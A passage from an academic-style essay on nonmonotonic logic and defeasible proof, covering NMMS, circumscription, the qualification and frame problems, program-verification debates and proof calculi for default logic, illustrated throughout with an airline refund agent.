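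Given two similar defaults, the rules of Kraus and colleagues allow the inference from "asked" to "not flown". NMMS doesn't, because asking and having flown aren't incompatible in the base.

The last row looks like a mistake. A customer who asked in time and is known not to have flown should clearly get a refund, but the refund doesn't follow from the airline's base. The implication reduces to "asked |~ refund, flown", which means that one can't accept that she asked while rejecting both that she is due a refund and that she has flown. The staff would surely agree, but nobody put it in the base. If we add it, the refund follows. The base still has no entry for a customer who asked in time and paid by card.

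### What the logical words add

Hlobil and Brandom prove three things about the extended language, and in each case the reason is fairly simple.

Every classically valid inference is good in the extension. For example, the rules reduce "flown or not flown", with no premises, to "flown |~ flown", which containment guarantees. Every other valid inference also reduces to implications that containment guarantees. If the reduction ended in an implication where no sentence appeared on both sides, we could make everything on its left true and everything on its right false, which would be a counterexample to the inference.

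The extension also adds no implications between atomic sentences. Each rule introduces a logical word, so an implication without logical words can only have come from the base. Such an extension is called *conservative*.

The logical words can also express any implication in the base. For example, "asked |~ refund" is in the base exactly when "if asked, then refund" is derivable from no premises. *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* makes the stronger claim that for every set of base implications there is a single complex implication that holds exactly when all of them do. This is straightforward if the system counts how often each premise occurs, because deriving the conditionals joined with "and" then requires only deriving each conditional. If premises form sets, as in our example, the rule for "and" on the right has an additional requirement, like the one for "or" on the left, so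 deriving the joined sentence requires slightly more.

An earlier calculus by Hlobil had similar aims and included an operator that marks implications as monotonic. An airline could use this operator to distinguish rules with no exceptions, such as a legal ban, from rules like r1.

Brandom also argues that logical words are special because anyone who can tell good inferences from bad ones can already do everything that using "if" requires. To decide whether to assert "if A, then B", they add A to what they accept and see whether B follows. MacFarlane (2008), in *Comments on Brandom, "Elaborating Abilities"*, finds this account exciting but thinks the person must also be able to combine abilities, for example by using the result of one as the input to another. He adds that what counts as logical may depend on which combinations we allow.

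His other objection applies more directly to the airline. Someone may accept "the match is struck, so it will light" in most circumstances but not when they also accept that the match is wet. Two people can accept the same conditionals given one set of background beliefs and disagree completely given another. So the conditionals a person accepts describe only part of how they reason. Counterfactuals don't help, because they depend on background beliefs too. A person will accept "If I jumped out of this building, I'd live" if they think there is a trampoline below, but not if they think there is a moat full of crocodiles.

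Hlobil and Brandom's semantics does represent this dependence. Brown describes their *range of subjunctive robustness*, the set of additions that would leave a given implication good. The range of "asked, so refund" excludes *flown*. Two airlines that agree about r1 but disagree about its exceptions therefore give the implication different ranges.

But MacFarlane is right about the logical words. In NMMS, the absence of an entry from the base never makes an implication derivable. Every rule derives good implications from good implications, so a larger base can only make more implications derivable. A sentence can thus express that asking in time implies a refund, but no derivable sentence expresses that asking in time and having flown fails to imply one. We learn that the implication fails by reducing it and checking that the result is not in the base. The lack of such sentences considerably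 limits what the logic makes explicit about rules whose exceptions matter as much as the rules.

In NMMS, proof captures everything that depends on "if", "and", "or" and "not", and a program can check each step. The defeasible and context-dependent part is in the base, whose entries are not proved. If a customer disputes the decision on her refund, the airline can prove that its decision follows from the entry "asked, flown, refund |~", but it can defend the entry itself only with the kind of reasons people give each other.

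### The base as input

Brown makes this division especially clear by describing the base as "raw, input data" and asking whether the rest of Hlobil and Brandom's construction is mathematically natural or just a series of convenient choices. Brown works in category theory, which studies constructions by how they relate to one another. An arbitrary base may have no sentence that behaves as the conjunction of two others, meaning one that is incompatible with exactly what the two are incompatible with together. Brown shows that one can add such sentences *freely*, which roughly means adding only what the definition requires. Category theorists call the relation behind such constructions an adjunction, and they already use adjunctions to account for the logical words of many other systems.

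This is good evidence that the logical part isn't arbitrary, but it has no bearing on whether "asked, so refund" belongs in the base, and Brown doesn't suggest that it does.

The base also has a large role in *base-extension semantics*, a related family of systems in which the meaning of logical words comes from what one can derive from atomic rules. *A generalised and modular proof-theoretic semantics for sequent systems* (2026) considers contraction, the principle that anything derivable from two copies of a premise is derivable from one. In base-extension semantics, if contraction holds for the atomic sentences in the base, it holds for all other sentences too, whereas restricting it to atomic sentences in ordinary sequent calculi sometimes loses theorems.

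*Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym, 2026) uses such bases to rework the theory of information behind the situated view. Dretske held that information must be about something, be true, and reach the receiver in a way that lets the receiver know it. Collinson and colleagues replace truth with *inferability*. Their unit of information, the "inferon", gets its meaning from a small base of its own and a shared base of atomic rules that describes the context. A message informs a receiver only if the receiver can derive its content from the rules in the message and the rules the receiver already had. A thermometer, for example, informs people who already accept the inference from its reading to the temperature.

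This gives an exact test of whether a message can inform a particular receiver, which the situated view lacked. It is less clear how the test applies to the airline's stale record. For Dretske, a record that wrongly shows an unused ticket carries no information that the ticket is unused. But if the agent's base contains the step from "the record shows an unused ticket" to "she has not flown", the agent can derive the conclusion even when the link is down. Collinson and colleagues require the inferences to be valid, and conjecture that information still has to be correct in some inferentialist sense, but they leave the details for later. They also start from intuitionistic logic, which is monotonic, so adding a notice that the link is down would not by itself remove the conclusion.

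### Building a base by dialogue

If the base is an input, someone has to produce it. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that does this through a conversation between an expert and a language model. The expert states what they accept and reject about a topic, and the model looks for *tensions*, combinations of accepted and rejected claims that seem incoherent. If the expert disputes a tension, the system drops it from the record. If the expert accepts it, they give up or refine one of the claims, and the system adds the corresponding implication to the base. The remaining entries come from containment.

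Allen tested the system on a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. The session ended with nineteen commitments and nine accepted implications. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented in a retrospective based on 8,820 emails, 666 issues and 152 teleconferences.

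That is an encouraging result for one session, though Allen calls it an existence proof, not an evaluation. Since the expert helped write the standard, the result doesn't show that the method can bring out anything an expert hasn't already considered. The expert can also correct only the tensions that the model generates. If none of the model's questions cover whether the airport link is working, the session won't reveal that the base lacks an entry for it.

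Allen then ran the base through an automated NMMS prover and reports that it is nonmonotonic and nontransitive, in ways that correspond to the reasons behind the standard's design. This is less convincing, because the base contains only the nine accepted implications and whatever containment requires, so adding almost any premise to one of the nine produces an implication that isn't there. For example, the expert accepted that delegation implies that responsibility is hierarchical, and also that delegation implies that responsibility is transitive. In the base, each conclusion follows from delegation alone, but not from delegation together with the other conclusion. The expert is unlikely to think that either conclusion is a reason to doubt the other, but nobody asked, and the system treats an implication that nobody discussed the same way as one the expert would reject.

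The prover illustrates how the logic handles chains of implications. The base contains an implication from the standard's definition of an entity to a claim about how to individuate entities, and another from that claim to one about the extended vocabulary. NMMS derives the classical principle that if both conditionals hold, so does the conditional from the definition to the claim about the vocabulary. It doesn't derive that last conditional on its own, so people can state the principle of chaining without requiring the base's implications to chain.

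### Whether a list can explain anything

The delegation example leads to the most serious objection to this view, which is that a base that has to list every good implication doesn't explain why any of them is good. For example, the only reason it offers for refunding a customer who asked in time and paid by card is that "asked, paid by card |~ refund" is on the list. If that implication is missing, the only explanation is that someone forgot to add it.

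The list would also be enormous. Each atomic sentence can be on the left of an implication, on the right, or absent, so three sentences give 27 implications that containment doesn't settle. Twenty sentences give about 3.5 billion. Sellars and Brandom found it implausible that people have countless premises ready in their heads, and it seems no more plausible that they have countless separate inferences ready.

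A defender can reply that the base is meant only to represent a practice, and that its inferences are good because of how people in that practice use words, challenge each other and settle disputes. The airline's agent doesn't need an account of what makes refund rules good either, but somebody has to tell it which ones are. The formal theory is useful because it shows exactly where that information enters.

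Nobody has to write the list of base implications by hand, either. An experimental extension of Allen's prover has seven kinds of schema that generate families of these implications when they are needed for a query. An example is "everything in this class is also in that one". One schema could cover every customer, much as one premise covered every pair of colours.

This answers the complaint about length better than the complaint about explanation. A schema that covers every customer still doesn't determine which further facts about a customer would leave the inference good. That requires general principles about when an inference stays good after a premise is added, such as cautious monotonicity, one of the rules of Kraus and colleagues. Cautious monotonicity would repair the delegation example. The airline could use their rules to fill out its base and then add the logical words with NMMS.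 Brandom could perhaps accept this and treat the rules as a summary of how people already reason. But a logic would then have added some of the good inferences to the base, and the claim that good inferences come before any logic would hold only for the ones that people supplied.

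## The view that no list of circumstances is complete

Someone has to think of each premise, default and entry in a base, and sceptics about formal proof doubt that anyone can think of enough. They argue that nobody can list all the conditions under which an action succeeds, that any fact may turn out to matter to a conclusion, and that a proof is about a model, not the world.

### The qualification problem

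Around 1960, McCarthy proposed a program that would choose its actions by proving that it should take them. The common-sense knowledge it would need was difficult to write down. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding enough conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition. This is the qualification problem, which came up earlier with the flashlight's burnt-out bulb.

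The airline's refund rule has it too. Suppose the airline wants to state exactly when paying a refund gives the right customer money that she is owed:

1. She asked within 24 hours of booking.
2. She has not flown any part of the ticket.
3. The airport's boarding data are getting through.
4. The gate staff scanned the right boarding passes.
5. The person asking is the customer, and not someone who has broken into her account.
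6. Her bank has not already taken the money back from the airline.
7. Nobody in the call centre is refunding the same ticket at this moment.
8. The card she paid with still exists.
9. The clocks did not change during the 24 hours, or the booking system allowed for it.
10. No court has frozen her assets.

There is no reason to think the tenth condition is the last. Some of the other conditions have exceptions of their own. If her bank took the money back and then returned it when the airline protested, condition 6 fails, but the airline still owes her the refund. The airline could end the list with "and nothing else is wrong". Like the premise "the record is right about this customer", that would cover every failure but give the agent nothing practical to check.

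It is enough for the sceptic that nobody can tell when such a list is finished, even though McCarthy doesn't prove that the list is infinite.

People can write a complete list of circumstances for a puzzle. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each stage with three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats still on the starting bank. The problem is then to get from 331 to 000, and the model includes nothing that could go wrong with the boat.

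Amarel's model doesn't follow from the English statement of the puzzle. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nobody said there isn't one. When told there are no bridges, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce, but thinks it would be cheating to silence him by adding sentences to the puzzle. The only sure way to do that might be to spell out Amarel's model in English.

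### Circumscription

McCarthy took all this as a reason for non-monotonic reasoning, and his own version of it is *circumscription*. People assume that a boat is usable unless something prevents its use, and that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. To make this exact, let P be the property of preventing an action, and let A(P) be the relevant facts about P. Circumscribing P in A(P) means adding every sentence of the following form, with any expression in place of Φ:

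If A(Φ), and everything that is Φ is P, then everything that is P is Φ.

In other words, if Φ meets all the requirements that the facts place on P, and covers nothing that P does not, then P covers nothing more than Φ. So something has the property P only if the facts require it to.

Suppose the airline's agent has two facts about what can prevent a refund:

- If the record shows a flown leg, FLOWN prevents the refund.
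- If a notice says that the link is down, STALE prevents the refund.

The record shows no flown leg, and there is no notice. If Φ is true of nothing, putting it in place of "prevents the refund" makes both sentences true, because their conditions are false. Everything that is Φ also trivially prevents the refund, since nothing is Φ. The circumscription therefore yields that nothing prevents the refund, and the agent can pay. If a notice arrives, the second sentence requires STALE to prevent the refund. An empty Φ no longer satisfies that sentence, so the agent can no longer conclude that nothing prevents the refund.

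Circumscription considers only the *minimal* interpretations, in which as few things as possible have a property P. McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) applied the method to the property of being abnormal in some respect, so that a reasoner prefers interpretations with as few abnormalities as possible.

Circumscription is a good answer to the inventive dunce. It gives "and nothing else is wrong" an exact meaning and specifies when the agent may assume it. Defenders of classical proof should like it, because once the extra sentences are added, every step is an ordinary classical deduction. For that reason, McCarthy denied that circumscription was a non-monotonic logic.

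Circumscription needs a good deal of information from outside, however, as McCarthy acknowledged. Somebody has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that the language can refer to. A program needs separate rules of thumb to decide when to circumscribe and when to take the result back. The result also depends on the choice of predicates. Circumscription can give different answers for a stack of blocks depending on whether the description uses *on* or *above*. McCarthy compares this choice to choosing a co-ordinate system in physics. A conclusion is only a conjecture that the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

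Adding a true and sensible fact can stop an agent from drawing the conclusions it needs. Suppose the airline's agent knows from past audits that at least one of today's booking records is wrong, but not which one. If it circumscribes "wrong", it concludes that exactly one record is wrong. But each record is the wrong one in some minimal interpretation, so the agent can't conclude that any particular customer's record is right, and it pays nobody. This situation is ordinary, since any airline with thousands of bookings knows that some of its records are wrong. Perlis, developing an idea of Israel's, argued that default logic and other non-monotonic formalisms also fail to reach common-sense conclusions under quite weak assumptions.

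The best-known difficulty comes from Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. The *frame problem* is how to state what an event leaves unchanged. If John wakes up and eats breakfast, he is still awake, but in classical logic this needs an axiom of its own, and so does every other fact that breakfast doesn't affect. McCarthy's proposal was to assume that facts persist through events unless something is abnormal, and then to minimise abnormality. Hanks and McDermott tried this on a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man with it. There are two minimal interpretations:

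| | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | gun loaded | man dead | he stops being alive at the shot |
| Unintended | gun unloaded | man alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each of the two models contains one abnormality and neither can have fewer, so we can conclude only that the man ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott show that default logic gives the same result.

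Other researchers soon found ways to prefer the intended interpretation, for example by making abnormalities happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott replied that the conclusion then depends mainly on this preference, which somebody has to justify separately for each kind of problem. The preference would be wrong if several years passed before the shot, because someone might well have unloaded the gun by then. In *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that justifying such priorities in general was an unsolved problem. He wrote that giving priority to earlier events works in programs of limited scope, but that people sometimes reason about the past from the present.

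Circumscription therefore doesn't complete the airline's list. Because of the qualification problem, the airline can't prove from the conditions it has listed and checked that a refund is right *whatever else is true*, though it can still prove that the refund is right if nothing else is wrong.

### Whether anything might be relevant

Even with a complete list, the agent would have to decide which facts to look at before each refund. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw this as the main obstacle to any mechanical account of thought. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that when people decide what to believe, any belief may bear on any other. Facts about plants can bear on astronomy if someone finds the connection. He also argued that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system it belongs to, including which alternative would be simplest overall.

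Fodor saw the frame problem as a symptom of this. In a later paper he defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. A program that assumes few facts change would have to count this as a huge number of changes, unless someone had already decided that being a fridgeon is not the kind of fact that matters. McCarthy makes such a decision when he chooses his predicates, and circumscription provides no way to make it.

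Other beliefs can be relevant to even the simplest logical step. Harman (1984) pointed out that people who believe p, and believe that if p then q, should not always infer q. If q is absurd in the light of their other beliefs, they should give up one of those two beliefs instead. Suppose the record gives the price of a ticket to Leeds as $4,000,000. The customer asked for a refund in time, and customers who ask in time get their money back. A sensible agent will doubt the recorded price rather than conclude that the customer should get $4,000,000.

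Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher, makes a similar claim about reasons for action. That an act would give someone pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but if the person enjoys the suffering of others, it is a reason not to. Other facts can strengthen or weaken a reason, or disable it as Pollock's undercutting defeaters do. Dancy concludes that general principles don't guide moral reasoning at all, a view called *particularism*. In the airline example, a request made three minutes after booking is a clear case for a refund, but if the card is stolen, the same haste suggests that a thief is trying to turn a ticket into cash.

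Horty replies that reasons can vary in this way while the principles behind them stay the same. On his account, a fact is a reason for a conclusion when it triggers a default that no other default excludes. The airline could have one default that supports a refund when the request is quick, and a higher-ranked one that supports holding the money when the request is quick and the card is stolen. A third could exclude the first whenever the card is stolen. A quick request then counts against a refund if the card is stolen and for one if it isn't, though none of the defaults has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, particularism then amounts to the claim that every general reason is potentially defeasible.

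This answers the argument that there are no principles because reasons vary, but it doesn't answer a particularist who asks for the next exception. For example, the police might ask the airline to pay the thief so that they can trace the account, and the three defaults would then give the wrong result. Asking experts for their exceptions won't uncover all of them, because people don't know them all. Devlin's *Modeling Real Reasoning* lists features of everyday reasoning from a study of intelligence analysts, including that reasoners often unconsciously use tacit knowledge that they may be unable to put into words.

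The relevance argument is compatible with proofs about a program that reads a fixed set of inputs. If a tool-call rule depends on five fields of the booking record, its designers have stipulated what is relevant, and a proof can cover every combination of values in those fields. The argument is an objection to the belief that the five fields are enough, which the designers can test but can't derive from the fields.

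### McDermott's withdrawal

Drew McDermott's colleagues took notice when he gave up on formalising common-sense knowledge in logic, because he had helped to invent one of the early non-monotonic logics. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, traces the project to Patrick Hayes, who proposed in 1978 that researchers formalise this knowledge in first-order logic without worrying yet about the programs that would use it. McDermott found that the proposal assumed much of thinking is deduction, but he had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup can work out how it came to be empty, but the cup and some general truths about soda don't entail the answer.

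McCarthy called the paper a recantation and said he was not discouraged. He said he would go on using logic even if things were as gloomy as McDermott claimed, largely because it was what he knew how to do. A note in his files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), has a better answer. It proposes asking which inferences people can usefully *carry out* as deductions, and points out that the answer changes over time. For example, people could not deduce that a program tests whether a number is prime until somebody gave the programming language a formal semantics. Each such advance took years of painfully slow work, and according to the note, common-sense physics will be no different.

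In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987), who had worked with McDermott on non-monotonic logic, agreed with most of McDermott's criticism but thought him too pessimistic. Doyle treated inference as something an agent does, and held that whether to do it depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. Most of what follows from anyone's beliefs is not worth inferring. On this view, a default is a preference for making a certain assumption. This fits the airline's policy of assuming the link is up, which is sensible mainly because wrong refunds are rare and cheap compared with refusing everyone.

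McDermott was probably right about thinking. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), also from McCarthy's files, calls logic "the only game in town", which is no longer true now that language models learn a great deal of common sense from text without any axioms. The same notes predict that anyone who devised a rival way of expressing common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. Developers who put compiled tool-call rules around a language model have reintroduced some of it, though for a different purpose. Such a rule only has to determine whether a refund may go through, not explain how the model came to propose it, and McDermott's criticism hardly applies to that use of deduction.

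### A proof concerns a model

In 1960, the American early-warning system reported the rising moon as a massive missile attack. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith asks whether proving the system correct, which nobody had done, would have prevented this error. He was writing for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, at a time when people were proposing systems that would launch missiles within seconds of a warning.

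Smith argued that a proof of correctness cannot show that a program's model fits the world. It shows that the program fits its specification, but both describe the world through a model, which leaves out almost everything. If the designers' model had included missiles and aircraft but not the moon, the specification would have left out the moon too, and the program could have met that specification perfectly. Smith complained that the word "correct" misleads people, who take it as a promise that the system will do what they want.

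The philosopher James Fetzer took the argument further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as an abstract structure from the same program as a cause of what a physical machine does. One can prove theorems about the abstract structure, as in pure mathematics. The machine's behavior depends on its circuits and power supply, which people can learn about only by observation. Fetzer concluded that verification could never be a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform.

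Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that he had misrepresented their field, since verification researchers knew that their proofs don't cover broken hardware. Barwise joined the discussion in 1989 and treated verification as applied mathematics, in which a theorem is always about a mathematical model of the thing being studied. The same year, William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young gave a more practical answer. They had verified a processor design, an assembler for it, and a compiler that produces code for the assembler, with each proof relying on the one before. They had also verified a small operating system, though for a different machine. Such work reduces what users have to take on trust, but they must still assume that the physical chip behaves like its design.

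McCarthy's side had already conceded the general point. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* says that within a model of a situation one does something very like proving that a plan will work, but that matching the model to the world takes other kinds of reasoning as well. So the two sides agree about what a proof is, and disagree mostly about how much it is worth. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, thought it debatable whether the things one can prove about an AI program are of any particular interest, but a proof that a compiled rule blocks the action it depends on would clearly interest anyone who has to run the agent. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, notes that many recorded computer failures came from human imprecision or carelessness, while others were so subtle that only experience revealed them. Proof does help with imprecision, but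 it would not have helped with the moon before somebody thought to consider it.

Nobody can strictly prove that a physical system, even a bridge, will behave well, because every such proof is conditional on a model. How much this matters depends on what happens when the model is wrong. *There will always be another moonrise* argues that reliable computer judgement requires someone to describe in advance all the circumstances that could affect it. It holds that this is impossible in principle for launching missiles on warning, and contrasts that case with the narrower problems on which expert systems had succeeded. The airline is somewhere in between. It can't foresee every exception either, but it can usually recover a wrong payment and add an eleventh condition to its list the next morning, whereas a mistaken launch might leave no opportunity to correct the system.

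### People and learned systems

Most of these arguments also apply to people. A clerk who has never thought about the airport link will pay the same wrong refund as the agent, and nobody reviews everything they believe before acting. People also work from an incomplete model of the world.

People do have one advantage, in that they can respond to a fact nobody told them to look for. According to the usual account of the 1960 alarm, an officer asked where the Soviet leader Khrushchev was, learned that he was in New York, and concluded that an attack was unlikely. A list of conditions for trusting a radar is very unlikely to have included Khrushchev's travel plans, so the case is a strong example of Fodor's point that any fact may turn out to be relevant.

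Language models share some of this advantage. If a customer mentions that this morning's flight was lovely, a language model may well notice that she has flown, whatever the record shows, while a program that reads only the record will not. This is a serious argument for leaving some decisions to learned judgement, and it is stronger now than when McCarthy and McDermott were arguing, because no learned system could then follow such a conversation.

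This doesn't show that learned systems have solved the qualification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* describes learning as the main alternative to McCarthy's method, and warns that the resulting reasoning may be too complex for anyone to characterise. A model that catches the remark about this morning's flight may miss a plainer one, and the airline has no list it can check to find out which. The ten written conditions at least allow a new employee to notice that nobody has ever checked the fourth.

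## Whether defeasible conclusions can be proved by a checkable procedure

When the airline's agent pays a refund by default, part of its reason is that nothing on record counts against paying. The five views differ on whether a derivation that rests on such a reason can be a proof. A program can check a classical proof line by line, looking only at the lines each step cites, and the proof remains valid when premises are added. New premises can defeat a defeasible derivation. It may also seem impossible to check such a derivation line by line, because "nothing counts against paying" is a claim about everything that the agent's facts and rules imply.

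Reiter's early proof method for default logic derived a conclusion by ordinary means and then required a separate check that the defaults it had used were consistent with the facts. Pkhakadze (2019) argues in *Sequent-Type Proof Systems for Three-Valued Default Logic* that such a method is not strictly a proof system, because the check takes place outside it. Someone who agrees with Israel could take this to confirm that only the derivation, not the check, belongs to logic.

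In 2002, Piero Bonatti and Nicola Olivetti published calculi that include the check in the proof itself, by combining ordinary proofs with proofs that something does *not* follow.

### Proving that something does not follow

An ordinary sequent Γ ⊢ Δ means that whenever everything in Γ is true, at least one sentence in Δ is true. An *antisequent* Γ ⊬ Δ means that some interpretation makes everything in Γ true and everything in Δ false. Bonatti gave a calculus for deriving antisequents in propositional logic, the part of classical logic that has "and", "or", "not" and "if" but no "every" or "some". The idea of proving rejections by rules goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz's work on Aristotle's syllogisms.

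The axioms are antisequents in which both sides contain only atomic sentences and no sentence appears on both. For example, "asked ⊬ flown" is an axiom, since we can simply let "asked" be true and "flown" false. The rules then build up more complex antisequents. Here are three of them:

- From Γ ⊬ Δ, A, derive Γ, (not A) ⊬ Δ.
- From Γ, A, B ⊬ Δ, derive Γ, (A and B) ⊬ Δ.
- From Γ ⊬ Δ, A, derive Γ ⊬ Δ, (A and B).

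The last rule works because making A false is enough to make "A and B" false, whereas an ordinary proof of "A and B" has to prove both parts. Every rule in the calculus has a single premise, so proofs never branch, which keeps them short. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Proof Complexity of Propositional Default Logic*, point out that a proof's total size grows at most with the square of the size of the antisequent.

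The calculus is sound and complete, so an antisequent is derivable exactly when the corresponding ordinary sequent is invalid. It has no weakening rule, because adding a premise can make a true antisequent false. For example, "asked ⊬ flown" is an axiom, but "asked, flown ⊬ flown" is false and has no proof.

### The refund, step by step

Let us take a simplified version of the airline's default:

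asked : not flown / refund

Deleting the justification, "not flown", leaves a rule with no exceptions, "asked / refund", which Bonatti and Olivetti call a *residue*. Their calculus proves statements of the form "facts and defaults |~ conclusion", meaning that the conclusion belongs to at least one extension. A proof can also include constraints, such as "¬L flown", which restricts it to extensions that do not contain "flown".

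1. asked ⊢ asked (the same sentence is on both sides)
2. asked, refund ⊢ refund (likewise)
3. asked, asked / refund ⊢ refund (1 gives the residue's premise, and 2 shows that its conclusion is enough)
4. asked, asked / refund |~ refund (from 3, as there are no justifications left to check)
5. asked, refund ⊬ flown (antisequent axiom)
6. asked, asked / refund ⊬ flown (from 5, since even the residue's conclusion does not yield "flown")
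7. ¬L flown; asked, asked / refund |~ refund (4, with 6 showing that the constraint is met)
8. asked, (asked : not flown / refund) |~ refund (from 7, exchanging the residue for the full default)

Strictly speaking, the constraint in line 7 concerns "not not flown", and two more steps with the rules for "not" remove the double negation. A program can check each line by comparing it with the rule it cites. Even line 5 only requires comparing two short lists.

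Now suppose the record shows that the customer has flown. Line 5 becomes

asked, flown, refund ⊬ flown

which has "flown" on both sides, so it is not an axiom. No other derivation can reach it either, because it is false and the calculus is sound.

The calculus allows only one other way to deal with a default, which is to show that its justification is contradicted and then discard it. The justification is contradicted here because "flown" is one of the premises. But without the default, "refund" would have to follow classically from "asked" and "flown", and it doesn't, so the calculus has no proof of "refund". Bonatti and Olivetti proved that the calculus is complete, so "refund" is in no extension.

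I think this answers the worry about checking, at least for rule systems of this size. The drawback is that a proof in this calculus has to apply one of the two treatments exactly once to every default in the theory, whereas in a classical proof we can cite the two premises we need and ignore the other four hundred. The last line of the proof lists all the defaults. A checker only has to look at the cited lines because they already contain everything that might have mattered.

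Line 8 remains a correct statement about a record that contains only "asked", even after we learn that the customer has flown. The same was true of the proofs that use the rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Israel could therefore still say that line 8 is a permanent truth about a set of sentences and doesn't settle whether to pay. But that truth is about what the airline's rules support, and a program can verify it, which is a large part of what the airline wanted from a proof.

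### One extension or all of them

The calculus above is credulous, since a proof needs only one extension that contains the refund. For sceptical reasoning, Bonatti and Olivetti gave a separate calculus for proving that a conclusion belongs to every extension.

Bonatti and Olivetti's original proof system works by cases. For a default with one justification, one branch of the proof assumes that the justification survives and the other assumes that it is contradicted. Both branches must reach the conclusion. The next default splits both branches again, so the number of branches can double with each default. Bonatti and Olivetti noticed this and designed an improved version, which has short proofs for some theories where the original needed exponentially long ones. But Beyersdorff and colleagues constructed other theories for which even the improved version needs exponentially long proofs.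 In these theories, a series of independent choices produces a huge number of extensions, which all contain the same conclusion but derive it in different ways.

Beyersdorff and colleagues show that credulous proofs, by contrast, need to be at most polynomially longer than proofs in the ordinary sequent calculus. A credulous proof only has to describe one extension, whereas a sceptical proof has to rule out every exception. The exponential result for sceptical proofs holds only for that calculus, and nobody had settled whether adding a version of the cut rule would shorten them.

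A short proof can also be hard to find. Beyersdorff and colleagues show that no efficient method can always find a credulous proof close to the shortest possible length unless large integers can be factored efficiently, which most cryptographers doubt. The same limit already applies to standard proof systems for propositional logic, so it has little to do with defaults. This gives the airline a reason to use a powerful program to search for proofs and a much simpler one to check them.

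### Tableaux for normal consequence

The preferential logics of Kraus and colleagues have a different kind of proof procedure, the *tableau*. It starts by assuming that the statement to be proved is false, then breaks this assumption into simpler parts, branching where there are alternatives. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the statement is proved. Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues give tableau procedures for four of these logics in *Analytic Tableaux Calculi for KLM Logics of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*.

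The main idea is to treat "more normal than" as a relation between possible worlds. A world is one of the most normal A-worlds if A is true in it and false in every world more normal than it. This definition turns a statement about what is most normal into two ordinary conditions that a tableau can handle.

Here is how it works for the airline. From the defaults "asked |~ refund" and "(asked and flown) |~ no refund", we want to prove "asked |~ not flown":

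1. Assume the opposite, so that some most normal asked-world *w* has a customer who has flown.
2. By the default for "asked", she gets a refund in *w*.
3. "Asked" is false in every world more normal than *w*, so "asked and flown" is false there too.
4. That makes *w* one of the most normal worlds for "asked and flown", and by the other default she gets no refund in *w*.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the branch closes.

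Proving this conclusion with the rules of Kraus and colleagues took seven lines. A tableau has the advantage of also giving an answer when a statement can't be proved, because a complete branch with no contradiction describes a counterexample. Giordano and colleagues turned their tableaux into decision procedures, which always stop with a correct yes or no, and implemented them in KLMLean, which was, as far as they knew, the first theorem prover for these logics.

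No line of this tableau had to show that something is unprovable, because preferential logic only covers which defaults follow from other defaults, and a new default never cancels an old result. The same restriction leaves it too weak to establish that paying by card is irrelevant, as we have already seen.

Some tableaux for stronger systems need to compare one branch with another. *Minimal entailment* is a simple form of circumscription in which a conclusion must hold in every interpretation that makes as few atomic sentences true as possible. For example, if the only fact is "asked", then "not flown" follows. In Olivetti's tableau for this relation, we may ignore a branch if another completed branch makes fewer of the same atomic sentences true, so a checker can't approve a branch by reading only that branch.

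Beyersdorff and Chew (2014), in *Tableau vs. Sequent Calculi for Minimal Entailment*, show that this dependence can be removed. They attach information about the other branches to each node, then translate the tableau into a sequent proof whose steps a program can check locally. The translation is efficient, and for some formulas the sequent calculus has short proofs where the tableau must be exponentially large. So even when a proof involves a comparison across all of its parts, its steps can be checked one at a time, as long as the lines contain the necessary information.

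### How hard the questions are

So far we have asked whether proofs exist. An airline would also want to know how long a program might take to answer. Computer scientists sort problems into classes according to how the time grows with the size of the input:

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | problems that a program can solve in polynomial time | checking a written proof |
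| NP | problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | can this formula be true? |
| coNP | problems where every "no" has such a certificate | is this formula always true? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | like NP, but the checker may also get free answers to NP questions | is this conclusion in some extension? |
| Π₂ᵖ | the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged | is this conclusion in every extension? |

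In 1992, Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently showed that the two questions about extensions in propositional default logic are *complete* for their classes (Thomas and Vollmer, *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, 2010). This means that each question belongs to its class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

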